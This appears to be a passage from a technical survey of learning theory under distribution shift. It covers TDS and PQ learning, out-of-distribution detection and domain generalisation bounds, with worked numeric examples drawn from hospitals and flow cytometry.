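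The proof connects TDS learning to identity testing, which checks from samples whether any predictor in H has a noticeably different average output on test inputs than on training inputs. The square root arises, as in Ben-David and Urner's lower bound, because small samples rarely repeat an input. Suppose the test distribution is uniform over a random half of m training inputs. If H fits random labels well, some predictor in H outputs +1 more often on that half than on training inputs in general, but the learner cannot detect this from a sample much smaller than √m.

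Ordinary agnostic learning for a known input distribution can require far fewer examples, because its sample size depends on a quantity that is never larger than the one used here. Certifying performance on an unknown test distribution can therefore require more data as well as more computation.

Stavropoulos also proved that, under his definition, agnostic TDS learning of halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs takes time at least d^Ω(1/ε) in the statistical query model, where an algorithm can obtain only approximate averages over the data. The best known algorithm takes time d^Õ(1/ε²). He derived the lower bound from the d^Ω(1/ε²) bound for agnostic learning without shift, given in the first section. His reduction turns a TDS learner with error ε into an agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε, so √ε replaces ε in the exponent 1/ε², which gives 1/ε.

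The exponent in the previous lower bound is only log(1/ε), up to smaller factors, but that bound also applies to realisable learning and to the standard definition. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) derives it from shifts hidden in a single random direction. Along that direction the test inputs match the first k moments of a Gaussian, and in all other directions they are exactly Gaussian. To detect such a shift, a statistical query algorithm needs either very precise averages or a number of queries exponential in a power of d.

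### What the hardness results assume

| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Exact error minimisation, as Rejectron needs, is intractable | P ≠ NP |
| Conjunctions are hard to PQ-learn, and halfspaces with a margin are hard to TDS-learn, for arbitrary training distributions | No polynomial-time PAC learner for DNF formulas |
| General halfspaces are hard to TDS-learn for arbitrary training distributions | No polynomial-time PAC learner for intersections of halfspaces |
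| Lower bounds for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs | No unproved assumption, but they cover only statistical query algorithms |
| Lower bounds for monotone functions and convex sets | No unproved assumption, since they follow from the number of examples needed |

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gives a subexponential-time algorithm. P versus NP is still open.

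The evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn is more closely related to the refuted hypothesis. Kalai and Kanade cite a 2016 proof by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, which assumes that it is hard to refute random k-SAT formulas, meaning to certify that they have no solution. A faster-than-exponential algorithm for 3-SAT need not run in polynomial time, so it does not by itself disprove this assumption, but it is a reason to be less confident in it. A polynomial-time method for refuting random formulas would remove this evidence. For intersections of many halfspaces, Klivans, Patel and colleagues cite separate cryptographic assumptions, which the refutation of the hypothesis neither proves nor disproves. The reductions are theorems and would hold even if any of these assumptions were false.

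### How often the learner may decline

The main objection to both models is that a learner can satisfy the definition while declining to predict on most of the inputs that matter. If training and test inputs do not overlap, a PQ learner may abstain on the entire test set. Goldwasser and colleagues give two bounds on test abstention. First, the abstention rate on test inputs is at most the rate on training inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. Second, for any Λ, consider the inputs that are at most Λ times as likely at test as in training. The probability of drawing such an input at test and abstaining on it is at most Λ times the abstention rate on training inputs.

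The bounds can be exact, as in the hospital example from the previous section, where older patients were 5 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the test data. A PQ learner with ε = 0.05 may abstain on every older patient, which gives an abstention rate of 5 per cent in training and 50 per cent at test. The total variation distance is 0.45 and older patients are ten times as likely at test, so both bounds also give 50 per cent. If the abstention rate on training inputs were limited to 0.5 per cent, the learner could abstain on at most a tenth of older patients, but by the trade-off for Rejectron, it would need about ten times as many examples for the same test error.

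TDS learning guarantees even less, because completeness applies only when the training and test distributions are identical. If their total variation distance is τ and the learner uses m test inputs, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ − mτ. With 10,000 test inputs, this bound guarantees nothing once τ reaches 0.0001. The moment-based learners accept more test sets than the definition requires, because they accept any whose moments are close enough to the training moments.

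The learner can also abstain mainly on people who are underrepresented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining may be better for those people than a wrong prediction, but that it can also do harm and give designers an excuse not to collect representative data. Their example is software that infers gender from photographs of faces, which earlier research had found to be highly inaccurate for people with dark skin. They advise against PQ learning for this task and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning.

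## Inputs from classes never seen in training

A deployed classifier often has to judge each input as it arrives, without the batch of test inputs that the learners in the previous section used to decide where to abstain. Some inputs may belong to classes absent from training, as when a classifier trained on ten animal species receives a photograph of an eleventh. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of labelling inputs from the K known classes correctly and flagging everything else as unknown. Most of the theory comes from *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), by Fang, Li and colleagues. They show that the task is impossible in general but possible in some special cases.

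### The risk on known and unknown inputs

A predictor h outputs one of the K known labels or "unknown". Let err_known(h) be the probability that it gives the wrong output on a random input from the known classes, and err_unknown(h) the probability that it gives a known label to a random unknown input. If a fraction α of test inputs are unknown, the risk of h is

risk_α(h) = (1 − α)·err_known(h) + α·err_unknown(h).

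With α = 0.2, a predictor that errs on 5 per cent of known inputs and 30 per cent of unknown ones has a risk of 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10.

All n training examples come from the known classes, so they carry no information about α or the inputs from unknown classes. A shift class here is a set of pairs of distributions, one for the known classes and one for the unknown classes. Fang and colleagues call the task learnable if a single learner's average risk approaches the smallest risk in H as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the shift class and every α.

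### When known and unknown inputs overlap

Suppose inputs from the only known class are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and unknown inputs are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.8. Each hypothesis in H accepts inputs up to a threshold t as known and flags the rest. Raising t from 0.8 to 1 lowers the error on known inputs from 0.2 to 0, but raises the error on unknown inputs from 0 to 0.2.

| Threshold | Risk if 20% are unknown | Risk if 50% are unknown | Risk if 80% are unknown |
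|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Best in H | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

For any threshold from 0.8 to 1, the excesses over the best risk at α = 0.2 and at α = 0.8 add up to 0.12, so at least one of them is 0.06 or more. Thresholds outside this range do no better. Neither more training data nor exact knowledge of both distributions would help, because the right threshold depends on α.

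The same reasoning gives a necessary condition for learnability. A learner's output does not depend on α, so its average risk is a straight line when plotted against α. The smallest risk in H is a straight line only if a single predictor is best, or arbitrarily close to best, on both known and unknown inputs. Otherwise it bends, as in the last row of the table, and no straight line can approach it at every α. Fang and colleagues therefore require, for every pair in the shift class and every α,

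min risk_α(h) = (1 − α)·min err_known(h) + α·min err_unknown(h),

where each minimum is over H. In the example, the right-hand side is always 0, but the left-hand side is 0.10 at α = 0.5. If the shift class contains only one pair of distributions, the condition is also sufficient, because the learner can return the predictor that does well on both without looking at any data.

This impossibility result is less serious than it sounds because it compares the learner with a predictor chosen for the true α. A user might be content with the threshold 0.9, which errs on 10 per cent of inputs whatever α is. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that a learner that knows α in advance can sometimes succeed despite overlap.

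### When every unknown distribution is allowed

If the shift class contains every pair of known and unknown input distributions, learning fails for any H whose predictors disagree about which inputs to flag. One predictor then accepts some input x that another flags. If every known and unknown input equals x, the first predictor is perfect on known inputs and the second on unknown inputs, but no predictor is perfect on both.

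Learning can fail even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap. Let the known inputs lie at 0.2 and 0.8 and the unknown ones at 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 accepts all the known inputs and a threshold of 0.4 flags all the unknown ones, but no threshold does both. Fang and colleagues prove that learning without overlap fails for every H of finite VC dimension if, for each input, some predictor in H flags it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a predictor in H may accept. In PAC learning, a finite VC dimension makes a class learnable, but here it prevents H from separating every possible set of known inputs from the rest.

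Researchers often evaluate detectors by the AUC, which does not involve α. The detector gives each input a score, and the AUC is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, with ties counting as half. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty remains. For example, suppose half of the known inputs are at x and half at x′, and the unknown inputs are either all at x or all at x′. Scoring the unknown location lower gives an AUC of 0.75, and scoring it higher gives 0.25. The learner cannot tell which case it faces, and any score's AUCs in the two cases add up to 1, so in one case its AUC is at least 0.25 below the best possible.

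### Restricted settings in which learning is possible

When known and unknown inputs don't overlap, a learner can succeed on a finite set of inputs by memorising its training examples and flagging everything else as unknown. It never accepts an unknown input, and it eventually sees nearly all the known ones. Fang and colleagues prove that, with one known class and an H that includes "always known", the task is learnable only if H contains every possible predictor except perhaps "always unknown". A large enough neural network meets this requirement on a finite set of inputs, but no fully connected network of fixed size makes the task learnable on an infinite set.

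Digital inputs are always finite in number, but a guarantee that relies on this has little practical value. If known inputs are spread evenly over N possibilities, a learner needs about 3N examples to see 95 per cent of them. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, N could be as large as about 10³⁰.

Another positive result assumes that the shift class contains only finitely many known distributions. Learning is then possible exactly when, for each known distribution, H contains a predictor that is nearly best on that distribution and on every unknown distribution that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues argue that this assumption fits practice, since designers have only finitely many data sets. However, a data set is only a sample from a distribution, so having ten data sets does not give a designer a list of ten distributions that includes the one met in deployment.

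The most informative case limits how concentrated the inputs can be. Fang and colleagues assume that an equal mixture of known and unknown inputs has a density between 1/b and b wherever inputs can occur, and that H contains a predictor with zero risk. The task is then learnable if H has finite Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to several labels. For example, if inputs lie between 0 and 1 and b = 4, the unknown inputs must fill at least an eighth of that range. The known inputs have a density of at least 0.5 wherever they occur, so 100 training examples would all miss a given stretch of that length filled with known inputs at most 0.16 per cent of the time. A stretch that long with no training examples is therefore evidence that the inputs there are unknown.

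### Letting the sample size depend on the distributions

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size for each ε and δ that works for every pair in the shift class. Non-uniform learnability lets the learner keep drawing examples until it decides to stop, with no sample-size limit shared by all pairs. They focus on telling known inputs from unknown ones, let the learner return any predictor, and assume that a perfect one exists. Knowing α then makes no difference, since a learner whose risk is at most ε·min(α, 1 − α) errs on at most a fraction ε of each kind of input.

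Even non-uniform learning is impossible if the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs do not overlap. Run any learner on known inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. After it stops, a narrow enough gap in the known inputs would almost certainly have gone unnoticed, and all the unknown inputs might sit at one point y in that gap. If the learner's risk is at most r on every pair, it can accept each such y with probability at most about r/α. It therefore accepts at most a fraction r/α of the evenly spread known inputs, so r is at least (1 − α)(1 − r/α), which simplifies to

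r ≥ α(1 − α).

If 10 per cent of test inputs come from classes never seen in training, no learner can guarantee a risk below 9 per cent. Accepting every input, which requires no training, already gives a risk of 10 per cent.

This argument also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that learning is possible if H is learnable in the ordinary agnostic sense and, for every pair, contains a predictor that is nearly best on both known and unknown inputs. A class in which each predictor accepts every input except one has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfect predictor for each pair in the argument, but it is not learnable in this setting.

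Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results use assumptions about the geometry of the inputs:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Known and unknown inputs more than τ apart | Yes | If the known region has bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and the known or unknown density is smooth | Yes | If the known region has bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
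| As above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with bounded diameter |

When known and unknown inputs are more than τ apart, a learner that accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a training example never accepts an unknown one. It can therefore decide when to stop by checking how many fresh known inputs it still rejects. This makes non-uniform learning possible without any limit on the size of the known region.

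A uniform guarantee needs such a limit. Suppose the known region has diameter at most R in n dimensions. The learner's proof covers it with M cubes, each small enough that one training example inside it makes the learner accept the whole cube. M is at most about (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ. Cubes with probability below ε/M can together contain at most ε of the known inputs, and the chance of missing any of the others is at most M·e^(−εN/M) with N examples. It is therefore enough to have

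N ≥ (M/ε)·ln(M/δ).

For R = 1, τ = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 5,200 examples in two dimensions and 63 trillion in ten.

If the known region can be arbitrarily large, it may contain any number of points spaced 2τ apart. Suppose there are 3N such points, of which a random 2N are known and equally likely. After N examples, the learner has seen at most half of the known points and cannot tell the rest from the N unknown points. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the learner's average risk is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2 on some pair.

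The smoothness assumption covers some cases in which known and unknown inputs touch. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the density of unknown inputs changes by at most 2s over any distance s. That density is 0 at every known input, so it is at most 2s within a distance s of any known input. The learner divides the line into cells of width s and accepts every cell that contains a training example. If the known region has length at most 1, then 160 cells of width 0.0125 cover everywhere it could lie. The accepted cells then contain at most 160 × 2 × 0.0125² = 5 per cent of the unknown inputs. By the formula above, about 31,000 examples are enough to also keep the error on known inputs below 5 per cent.

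If the known region is convex, the learner can accept the convex hull of its training examples, the smallest convex set that contains them, and again never accept an unknown input. But if most known inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample misses nearly all of them. Requiring the known inputs to have a probability density rules this out, but they may still lie so close to the edge that no single sample size works for every pair.

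These results help explain why practical detectors succeed, since many rely on distance from the training data. Fang and colleagues likewise find that a nearest-neighbour detector works when unknown inputs are far away and the set of inputs is closed and bounded. But τ or the degree of smoothness must be known in advance, and training data from the known classes cannot confirm either. Detectors also often measure distance in a neural network's representation, which may place an unknown class close to a known one.

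### When H describes the known region

One can instead assume that the known region belongs to H and allow any distributions inside and outside it. With one known class, this is learning from positive examples only. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier result that, when the learner may return any predictor, learning is possible if and only if the class of all intersections of finitely many regions in H has finite VC dimension.

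The learner accepts an input only if it lies in every region in H that contains all the training examples. For axis-aligned rectangles, these inputs form the smallest rectangle around the examples. Intersections of rectangles are rectangles, so taking intersections leaves the VC dimension at 4 in the plane. Linear classifiers in the plane have VC dimension 3, but their intersections include all convex polygons, which have infinite VC dimension. Linear classifiers are therefore not learnable from positive examples. The class that disproved the conjecture is not learnable from positive examples for the same reason, because its intersections can exclude any finite set of inputs.

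A learner that must return a member of H may be unable to give the safe answer. Suppose H consists of the regions {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for each i from 3 upwards. After seeing only 1s and 2s, the safe answer is {1, 2}, which is not in H. The learner can instead return {1, 2, i} with i chosen at random from a long list, so that it is unlikely to accept any particular unknown input. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when H has finite VC dimension and always permits such a choice, with a list whose length depends only on the required accuracy. Some classes can be learned only by a learner that randomises.

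### What unlabelled test inputs add

The class with VC dimension 1 that cannot be learned from known inputs alone can be learned once the learner also sees unlabelled test inputs. As with the intervals in the previous section, a PQ learner can abstain where test inputs cluster in a gap in the training data. With enough training and test data, it therefore rarely accepts unknown inputs or flags known ones. Without test inputs, the α(1 − α) bound applies however many training examples there are.

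Test inputs can also help a learner choose the threshold in the overlap example. Only unknown inputs lie above 1, and 80 per cent of them do. If a learner knows the two distributions and finds 64 per cent of test inputs above 1, it can infer that α is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 and so choose the threshold 0.8.

In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) prove that a learner can need on the order of d/ε² unlabelled examples, where d is the VC dimension, however many positive examples it has.

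A PQ learner may label a new kind of input if the rules in H that fit the training data agree on its label, whereas a detector must flag every input from a new class. The detection guarantee assumes that known classes look the same at test time as in training, so a low false-alarm rate carries over to test time. If a hospital starts to see older patients with familiar diseases, that assumption fails, and the detector may flag all of them.

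## New domains drawn from the same population of domains

In domain generalisation, a learner receives labelled data from several domains and must predict well on a domain it has not seen. The main guarantees assume that the training domains and the new domain are all random draws from one population. For example, a learner cannot tell from one hospital's records how patients elsewhere differ, but it can learn this from many hospitals' records if new hospitals differ from the old ones in much the same way as the old ones differ from each other.

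### Domains in the place of examples

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) describes this setting as sampling in two stages, a model it credits to Baxter. The population is a probability distribution μ over domains. The training data consist of m labelled examples from each of k domains drawn independently from μ, and the new domain is one more draw from μ.

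The application is flow cytometry, which measures properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Each patient is a domain and each cell is an input. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist must separate the lymphocytes from the other cells by hand. A laboratory's archive contains data from many patients whose cells an expert has already sorted. Both the mix of cells and the probability of each label given the measurements can change from patient to patient, so the model allows covariate shift, concept shift or both.

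The i.i.d. proof for a finite class from the first section works again, with domains in the place of examples. Suppose some predictor in H has an error of at most τ on every domain, and suppose the learner has enough data from each training domain to know every predictor's error there. Call a predictor bad if its error exceeds τ on more than a fraction γ of the population. A bad predictor passes on all k training domains with probability at most (1 − γ)^k. A learner that returns any predictor that passes on all of them therefore avoids the bad ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

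k ≥ (1/γ)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With 1,000 predictors, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 231 hospitals, where before it was 231 patients. Having more patients per hospital does not reduce the number of hospitals needed. With only ten hospitals, a predictor that fails on 5 per cent of the hospitals in the population passes on all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

### Low average error or low error on nearly every domain

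Early work on domain generalisation, including that of Blanchard and colleagues, aimed for a low average error over the population of domains. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, observe that this goal reduces to ordinary learning. If the learner keeps only one example from each training domain, these examples are i.i.d. draws from the mixture of all domains. Any PAC or agnostic learner then has its usual guarantee on the mixture, where its error equals its average error over domains.

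An average error can hide large differences between domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that a predictor with an average error of 0.25 may make no errors in three quarters of the domains and be wrong about everyone in the rest. The problem shrinks as the average falls, because at most a fraction (average error)/τ of domains can have an error above a threshold τ. For τ = 0.3, an average of 0.01 leaves at most 3.3 per cent of domains above the threshold, but an average of 0.25 could leave 83 per cent.

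The best predictor can also differ between the two goals. In an example from the same paper, one predictor errs 30 per cent of the time on every domain, and a second makes no errors on half of the domains and errs 50 per cent of the time on the others. Training on the pooled data selects the second predictor, whose average error is 25 per cent. A learner that must keep the error at or below 30 per cent on nearly every domain has to choose the first.

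No learner can guarantee low error on every conceivable domain without restrictions on how domains differ. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) add in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that aiming for this tends to produce overly cautious predictors. They propose choosing a fraction q and minimising the error level that a predictor does not exceed on a fraction q of domains. In the example above, the uneven predictor is better for q up to 0.5, where its level is 0 and the steady predictor's is 0.3, and the steady predictor is better for any larger q.

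Their algorithm estimates this level from the errors on the training domains, which it smooths so that the estimated distribution extends beyond the largest observed error. They prove that the estimate converges as the numbers of domains and examples grow, whatever the type of shift, but acknowledge that the bound is tight only with many domains. As with the ten hospitals, a handful of domains contains little information about the worst 5 per cent of the population.

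### Using unlabelled inputs from the new domain

Blanchard and colleagues let the predictor depend on the new domain's unlabelled inputs as well as on the input it has to label. This helps when the input distribution indicates which labelling rule applies. Suppose each patient has an offset b between 0 and 1, the measurements of that patient's cells are spread evenly from b to b + 1, and the correct threshold is b + 1/2. If all offsets are equally likely, the best fixed threshold is 1, which mislabels 25 per cent of cells on average and 50 per cent for patients at either extreme. A predictor that uses the mean of the patient's measurements as its threshold makes almost no errors, given enough cells, and the learner can discover this rule from earlier patients.

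Blanchard and colleagues prove that if a domain's input distribution always determines its labelling rule, the best predictor that takes this distribution into account does as well on almost every domain as the best predictor designed for that domain alone. Their algorithm approaches the lowest possible average error as the number of domains, the examples per domain and the unlabelled test inputs all grow. It did better than training on pooled data in experiments on synthetic data and three real applications. The assumption about the labelling rule is plausible for cell sorting, because the expert who supplies the labels also works from the unlabelled measurements.

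### What a learner gains from knowing which data belong together

The reduction to one example per domain wastes most of the data. Garg and colleagues show that a learner can solve some problems much faster when the data identify which examples come from the same domain than when it gets only the mixture.

One such problem is label noise that varies between domains. Suppose the same rule is correct at every hospital, but one hospital records 10 per cent of its labels wrongly and another 40 per cent. The learner trains a separate predictor on each hospital's data, using a method that handles noise at a constant rate, then uses it to relabel one held-out patient from that hospital. The relabelled patients form an i.i.d. sample from the mixture with almost no noise, so an ordinary learner can learn the rule from them. If the learner doesn't know which patients come from the same hospital, the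 noise rate appears to vary from patient to patient, which makes efficient learning much harder.

Decision trees give a larger gain under a stronger assumption. A tree with s leaves asks about one bit of the input at a time and assigns a label at each leaf. Garg and colleagues assume that all the examples in a domain belong to the same leaf, so they share a label and all the answers that lead to it. For each training domain with label 1, the learner lists every bit that has the same value in all of that domain's examples. It then outputs 1 for any input that matches at least one list. The list always includes the conditions that define the leaf, so the learner never wrongly outputs 1. With inputs of n bits, its expected error is below

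s/k + 2n/m.

For a tree with 10 leaves and inputs of 20 bits, 400 domains with 1,600 examples each bring this to 5 per cent. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, whereas the fastest method that Garg and colleagues cite for ungrouped data takes time n^O(log s). But the assumption is artificial, since few real hospitals have patients who all share one label.

Their third result concerns features that predict the label in some domains only. The learner keeps a feature only if its correlation with the label is at least β in every training domain. If each unreliable feature's correlation has at least a 10 per cent chance of falling clearly below β in a random domain, the learner still keeps that feature after k domains with probability at most 0.9^k. The number of domains needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features and does not depend on the target error ε.

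They tested a softer version of this rule by classifying web pages from computer science departments as belonging to academic staff or students. They trained on 711 pages from four universities and tested on 2,054 pages from 100 others. Penalising words whose correlation varied between universities generally gave lower error than choosing words by overall correlation. One of the rejected words was "19", which predicted student pages at some universities because the files recorded the download time and someone had downloaded those pages at 7 p.m. The theorem does not explain this success, because with 547 words and 95 per cent confidence its argument requires about 89 training universities rather than four.

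### Domain learnability and the domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues determine, up to logarithmic factors, how many domains a learner needs for low error on nearly every domain. Let G be a family of possible domains. The learner knows G but not the population μ over it. The learner must return a predictor h such that, for a random domain D from μ,

probability that err_D(h) > τ is at most γ.

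The pair (H, G) is learnable for given τ, α, γ and δ if there are finite numbers k and m such that some algorithm achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ from k domains and m examples per domain. The same k, m and algorithm must work for every μ under which a single predictor in H has error at most τ − α on every domain. The learner's error limit is α higher than that predictor's. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, some predictor errs at most 20 per cent of the time on every domain, and the learner may err up to 30 per cent of the time. The smallest sufficient k is called the domain sample complexity.

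This number depends on how H and G interact. H shatters a set S of domains if, for every subset E of S, some predictor in H has error below τ − α on each domain in E and error above τ on every other domain in S. The domain shattering dimension g is the size of the largest set that H shatters. It resembles the VC dimension, with domains in place of points and "low error" and "high error" in place of the two labels. Its thresholds are the same for every domain, whereas those of an older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, can vary between domains. The fat-shattering dimension can be large even when every predictor in H meets the target.

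g can equal the number of domains. Suppose ten hospitals each treat a single type of patient found nowhere else. Every patient has label 1, and H contains all 1,024 ways to label the ten types. For any subset of the hospitals, the predictor that outputs 1 for exactly their patients has error 0 in those hospitals and error 1 in the rest. H therefore shatters all ten domains, and g = 10.

A learner that knows this family needs no data, since it can return "always 1". The dimension matters once the labels are uncertain. Suppose each hospital has a second version in which every patient has label 0, and the population contains one version of each hospital, but the learner doesn't know which. All ten hospitals are equally likely to be drawn. The dimension is still 10, because no predictor has low error on both versions of a hospital, but the learner now has to see a hospital to know its label.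 After ten random draws, it has missed about 35 per cent of the hospitals on average, and it guesses wrong on half of those. It takes 22 draws to bring the expected share of hospitals it gets wrong below 5 per cent.

At the other extreme, suppose the predictors in H disagree only about children, possibly in arbitrarily complex ways, and every hospital in the family treats only adults. All predictors then have the same error in any given hospital. Shattering even one domain requires two predictors with different errors on it, so g = 0. If any predictor in H meets the target, they all do, and the learner can return any of them without seeing any domains.

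### The min-max algorithm and its bounds

The algorithm of Dwork and colleagues estimates every predictor's error on each training domain and returns the predictor whose largest estimated error is smallest. Of the steady and uneven predictors from earlier, it returns the steady one once the training data include a domain on which the uneven one fails. The user does not have to choose τ or α. If H has VC dimension d, on the order of (d + ln(k/δ))/ε² examples from each domain are enough to make all the estimates accurate to within ε.

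Suppose some predictor in H has error at most τ − α − 2ε on every domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population on which the returned predictor's error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

(g·ln²k + ln(1/δ))/k.

Ignoring logarithms, about g/γ domains are therefore enough.

The proof first shows that the returned predictor has error below τ − α on every training domain, since the estimates can mislead the learner by at most 2ε. It then treats each predictor as a rule that labels domains: 1 if the error is above τ, 0 if it is below τ − α, and undefined in between. These rules have VC dimension g. On k domains, a list of k^O(g·ln k) complete labellings is enough to match every rule wherever it is defined. As in the finite case, the chance that a bad rule labels all k training domains 0 falls exponentially with k, so for large enough k this decrease outweighs the length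 of the list. The undefined labels make the list longer than in ordinary VC theory, which is why the bound contains ln²k instead of ln k.

The lower bound uses pairs of domains like the two versions of each hospital. Dwork and colleagues take g shattered domains and give each a counterpart with the labels reversed, diluted with inputs that every predictor in H labels correctly. For τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, no predictor has error below 0.222 on both members of a pair. The population puts most of its probability on an easy domain and spreads the rest over one unknown member of each pair. A learner that has seen no domain from a pair can only guess which member is present, so the share of failures is at least the smaller of a constant and a constant multiple of (g + ln(1/δ))/k.

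This does not quite match the upper bound, because it applies to learners that must reach an error below 0.222, not 0.3, and to the family with the extra domains added. The ten hospitals in which everyone has label 1 show why some such addition is necessary. The dimension can also be hard to compute, as the VC dimension often is.

### Why ordinary learnability is enough

Dwork and colleagues prove that if H has VC dimension d, then

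g = O(d·log(1/α))

for every family of domains and every threshold τ. Finite VC dimension therefore makes g finite for any fixed margin, so every class that is PAC learnable is also learnable in this setting. The converse fails, because H can have infinite VC dimension in the example with adult patients.

A counting argument explains the bound. If H shatters g domains, it contains a predictor for each of their 2^g subsets. A standard result about codes lets us choose 2^(cg) of these subsets, for some constant c > 0, so that any two differ on at least a quarter of the domains. On each domain where two subsets differ, one predictor has error below τ − α and the other has error above τ, so they disagree on more than a fraction α of that domain's inputs. They therefore disagree on more than a fraction α/4 of the inputs when all g domains are pooled with equal weight. But a class of VC dimension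 d contains at most about (C/α)^d predictors that are this far apart, for some constant C. So 2^(cg) is at most about (C/α)^d, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

The logarithm is necessary. Thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, can shatter four domains when τ = 0.3 and α = 0.01, and seven when α is reduced to 0.001. In these domains the correct label alternates between 1 and 0 along the line, so moving the threshold slightly can push the error just above 0.3 or just below 0.3 − α. If the labels in each of four domains alternate in a suitable pattern, 16 thresholds produce all 16 combinations of high and low error.

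### Domains that an adversary chooses

Hospitals with large research archives are not a random sample of all hospitals. In *Rural Readiness* (October 2026), Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu drop the assumption that domains are drawn from a population and let an adversary choose the k training domains and the test domain. They assume only that some predictor in H has error at most a on every training domain.

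No learner can guarantee low test error under such a weak assumption, so the benchmark is instead the worst predictor not ruled out by the training domains. For some b > a, a predictor is ruled out if its error exceeds b on any training domain. On every test domain, the learner's error must be at most ε above that of the worst remaining predictor. In the threshold example from the first section, the true threshold is 0.7 and training inputs stop at 0.5. The threshold 1.000 is not ruled out, and it errs on 60 per cent of test inputs, so the guarantee is almost worthless. The guarantee is useful when the training domains are varied enough to rule out every predictor that would do badly on the test domain.

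Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labelled examples required in the worst case is

(b/(b − a)²)·k·(d + ln(1/δ)).

The factor k arises because some bad predictors may fail in only one hospital, so the learner needs a substantial sample from every hospital. If the benchmark also includes predictors that fail on up to a fraction γ of the training domains, 1/γ replaces k. A predictor outside this larger benchmark fails in more than a fraction γ of the hospitals, so data from a random selection of them will show that it fails. With 1,000 hospitals, d = 100, a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, this reduces the total from about two million to 40,000 examples, ignoring constants, logarithms and the δ term. The larger benchmark also prevents one hospital with corrupted records from determining the result, as can happen with the min-max algorithm.

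A small labelled sample from the test domain does not reduce these numbers in the worst case. It starts to help only at about d/ε² examples, which would be enough to learn without the training domains. A few test labels help a lot in Hanneke and Kpotufe's example of recognising objects by shape or by background, but that is an easier kind of problem.

Dwork and colleagues also apply the larger benchmark to domains sampled from a population. The min-max algorithm needs on the order of k·d labelled examples in total, while the new method needs about d/γ. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the bound on the share of new domains that fail increases by γ. The work is purely theoretical.

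### A bound that depends on the geometry of representations

Wang, Bai and colleagues (November 2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, return to average error and bound the gap between average error on new domains and average training error. Two terms of their bound are Rademacher complexities. One measures how well the errors of predictors in H can match random signs assigned to the training domains, and the other measures how well the predictors fit random signs within each domain. A third term shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, and a fourth is of order

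√((C − 1)·ln(2/δ)/(k·K)).

Here C measures how far domains differ from the population's mixture. For example, C is at most 2 if no representation is more than twice as likely in any domain as in the mixture. K is a lower bound on the curvature of the space of representations, where a small sphere has a larger curvature than a large one. The theorem assumes covariate shift, a finite C, a positive K and a loss that changes slowly with distance in that space.

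The fourth term improves on a simpler argument only when the curvature is strong. The simpler argument is that errors lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one training domain changes their average by at most 1/k. The corresponding limit in the new proof is √(8(C − 1)/K)/k, which is smaller only if K exceeds 8(C − 1).

Wang and colleagues ran experiments on three image collections, each with four domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on some domains and tested on one they had left out. Placing representations on smaller spheres usually reduced the gap between test and training error, and so did using more training domains. Photographs were an exception in both experiments. A smaller gap can result from a higher training error as well as from a lower test error. The creators of the collections chose the four domains deliberately, so the experiments do not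 test the sampling assumption.

### Hospitals that the guarantee misses

The bounds on near-worst-case error are useful only if one predictor does reasonably well in every domain. If the correct labels in half of the hospitals are the reverse of those in the other half, every predictor has an error of at least 50 per cent in some hospital, and training on more hospitals does not help. A predictor that adapts to the new hospital's unlabelled inputs might still succeed, as with the offsets in cytometry. Dwork, Hu and Shao leave open whether unlabelled inputs from the new domain can reduce the number of training domains needed below their lower bound.

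Even when a good common predictor exists, the guarantee allows failure on a fraction γ of domains and does not limit which ones. If rural hospitals make up 3 per cent of the population and γ is 5 per cent, the learner may fail in all of them. Any γ below 3 per cent rules out failure in every rural hospital at once, but ruling out failure in a particular one requires a γ below that hospital's share of the population. The required number of training domains grows in proportion to 1/γ.

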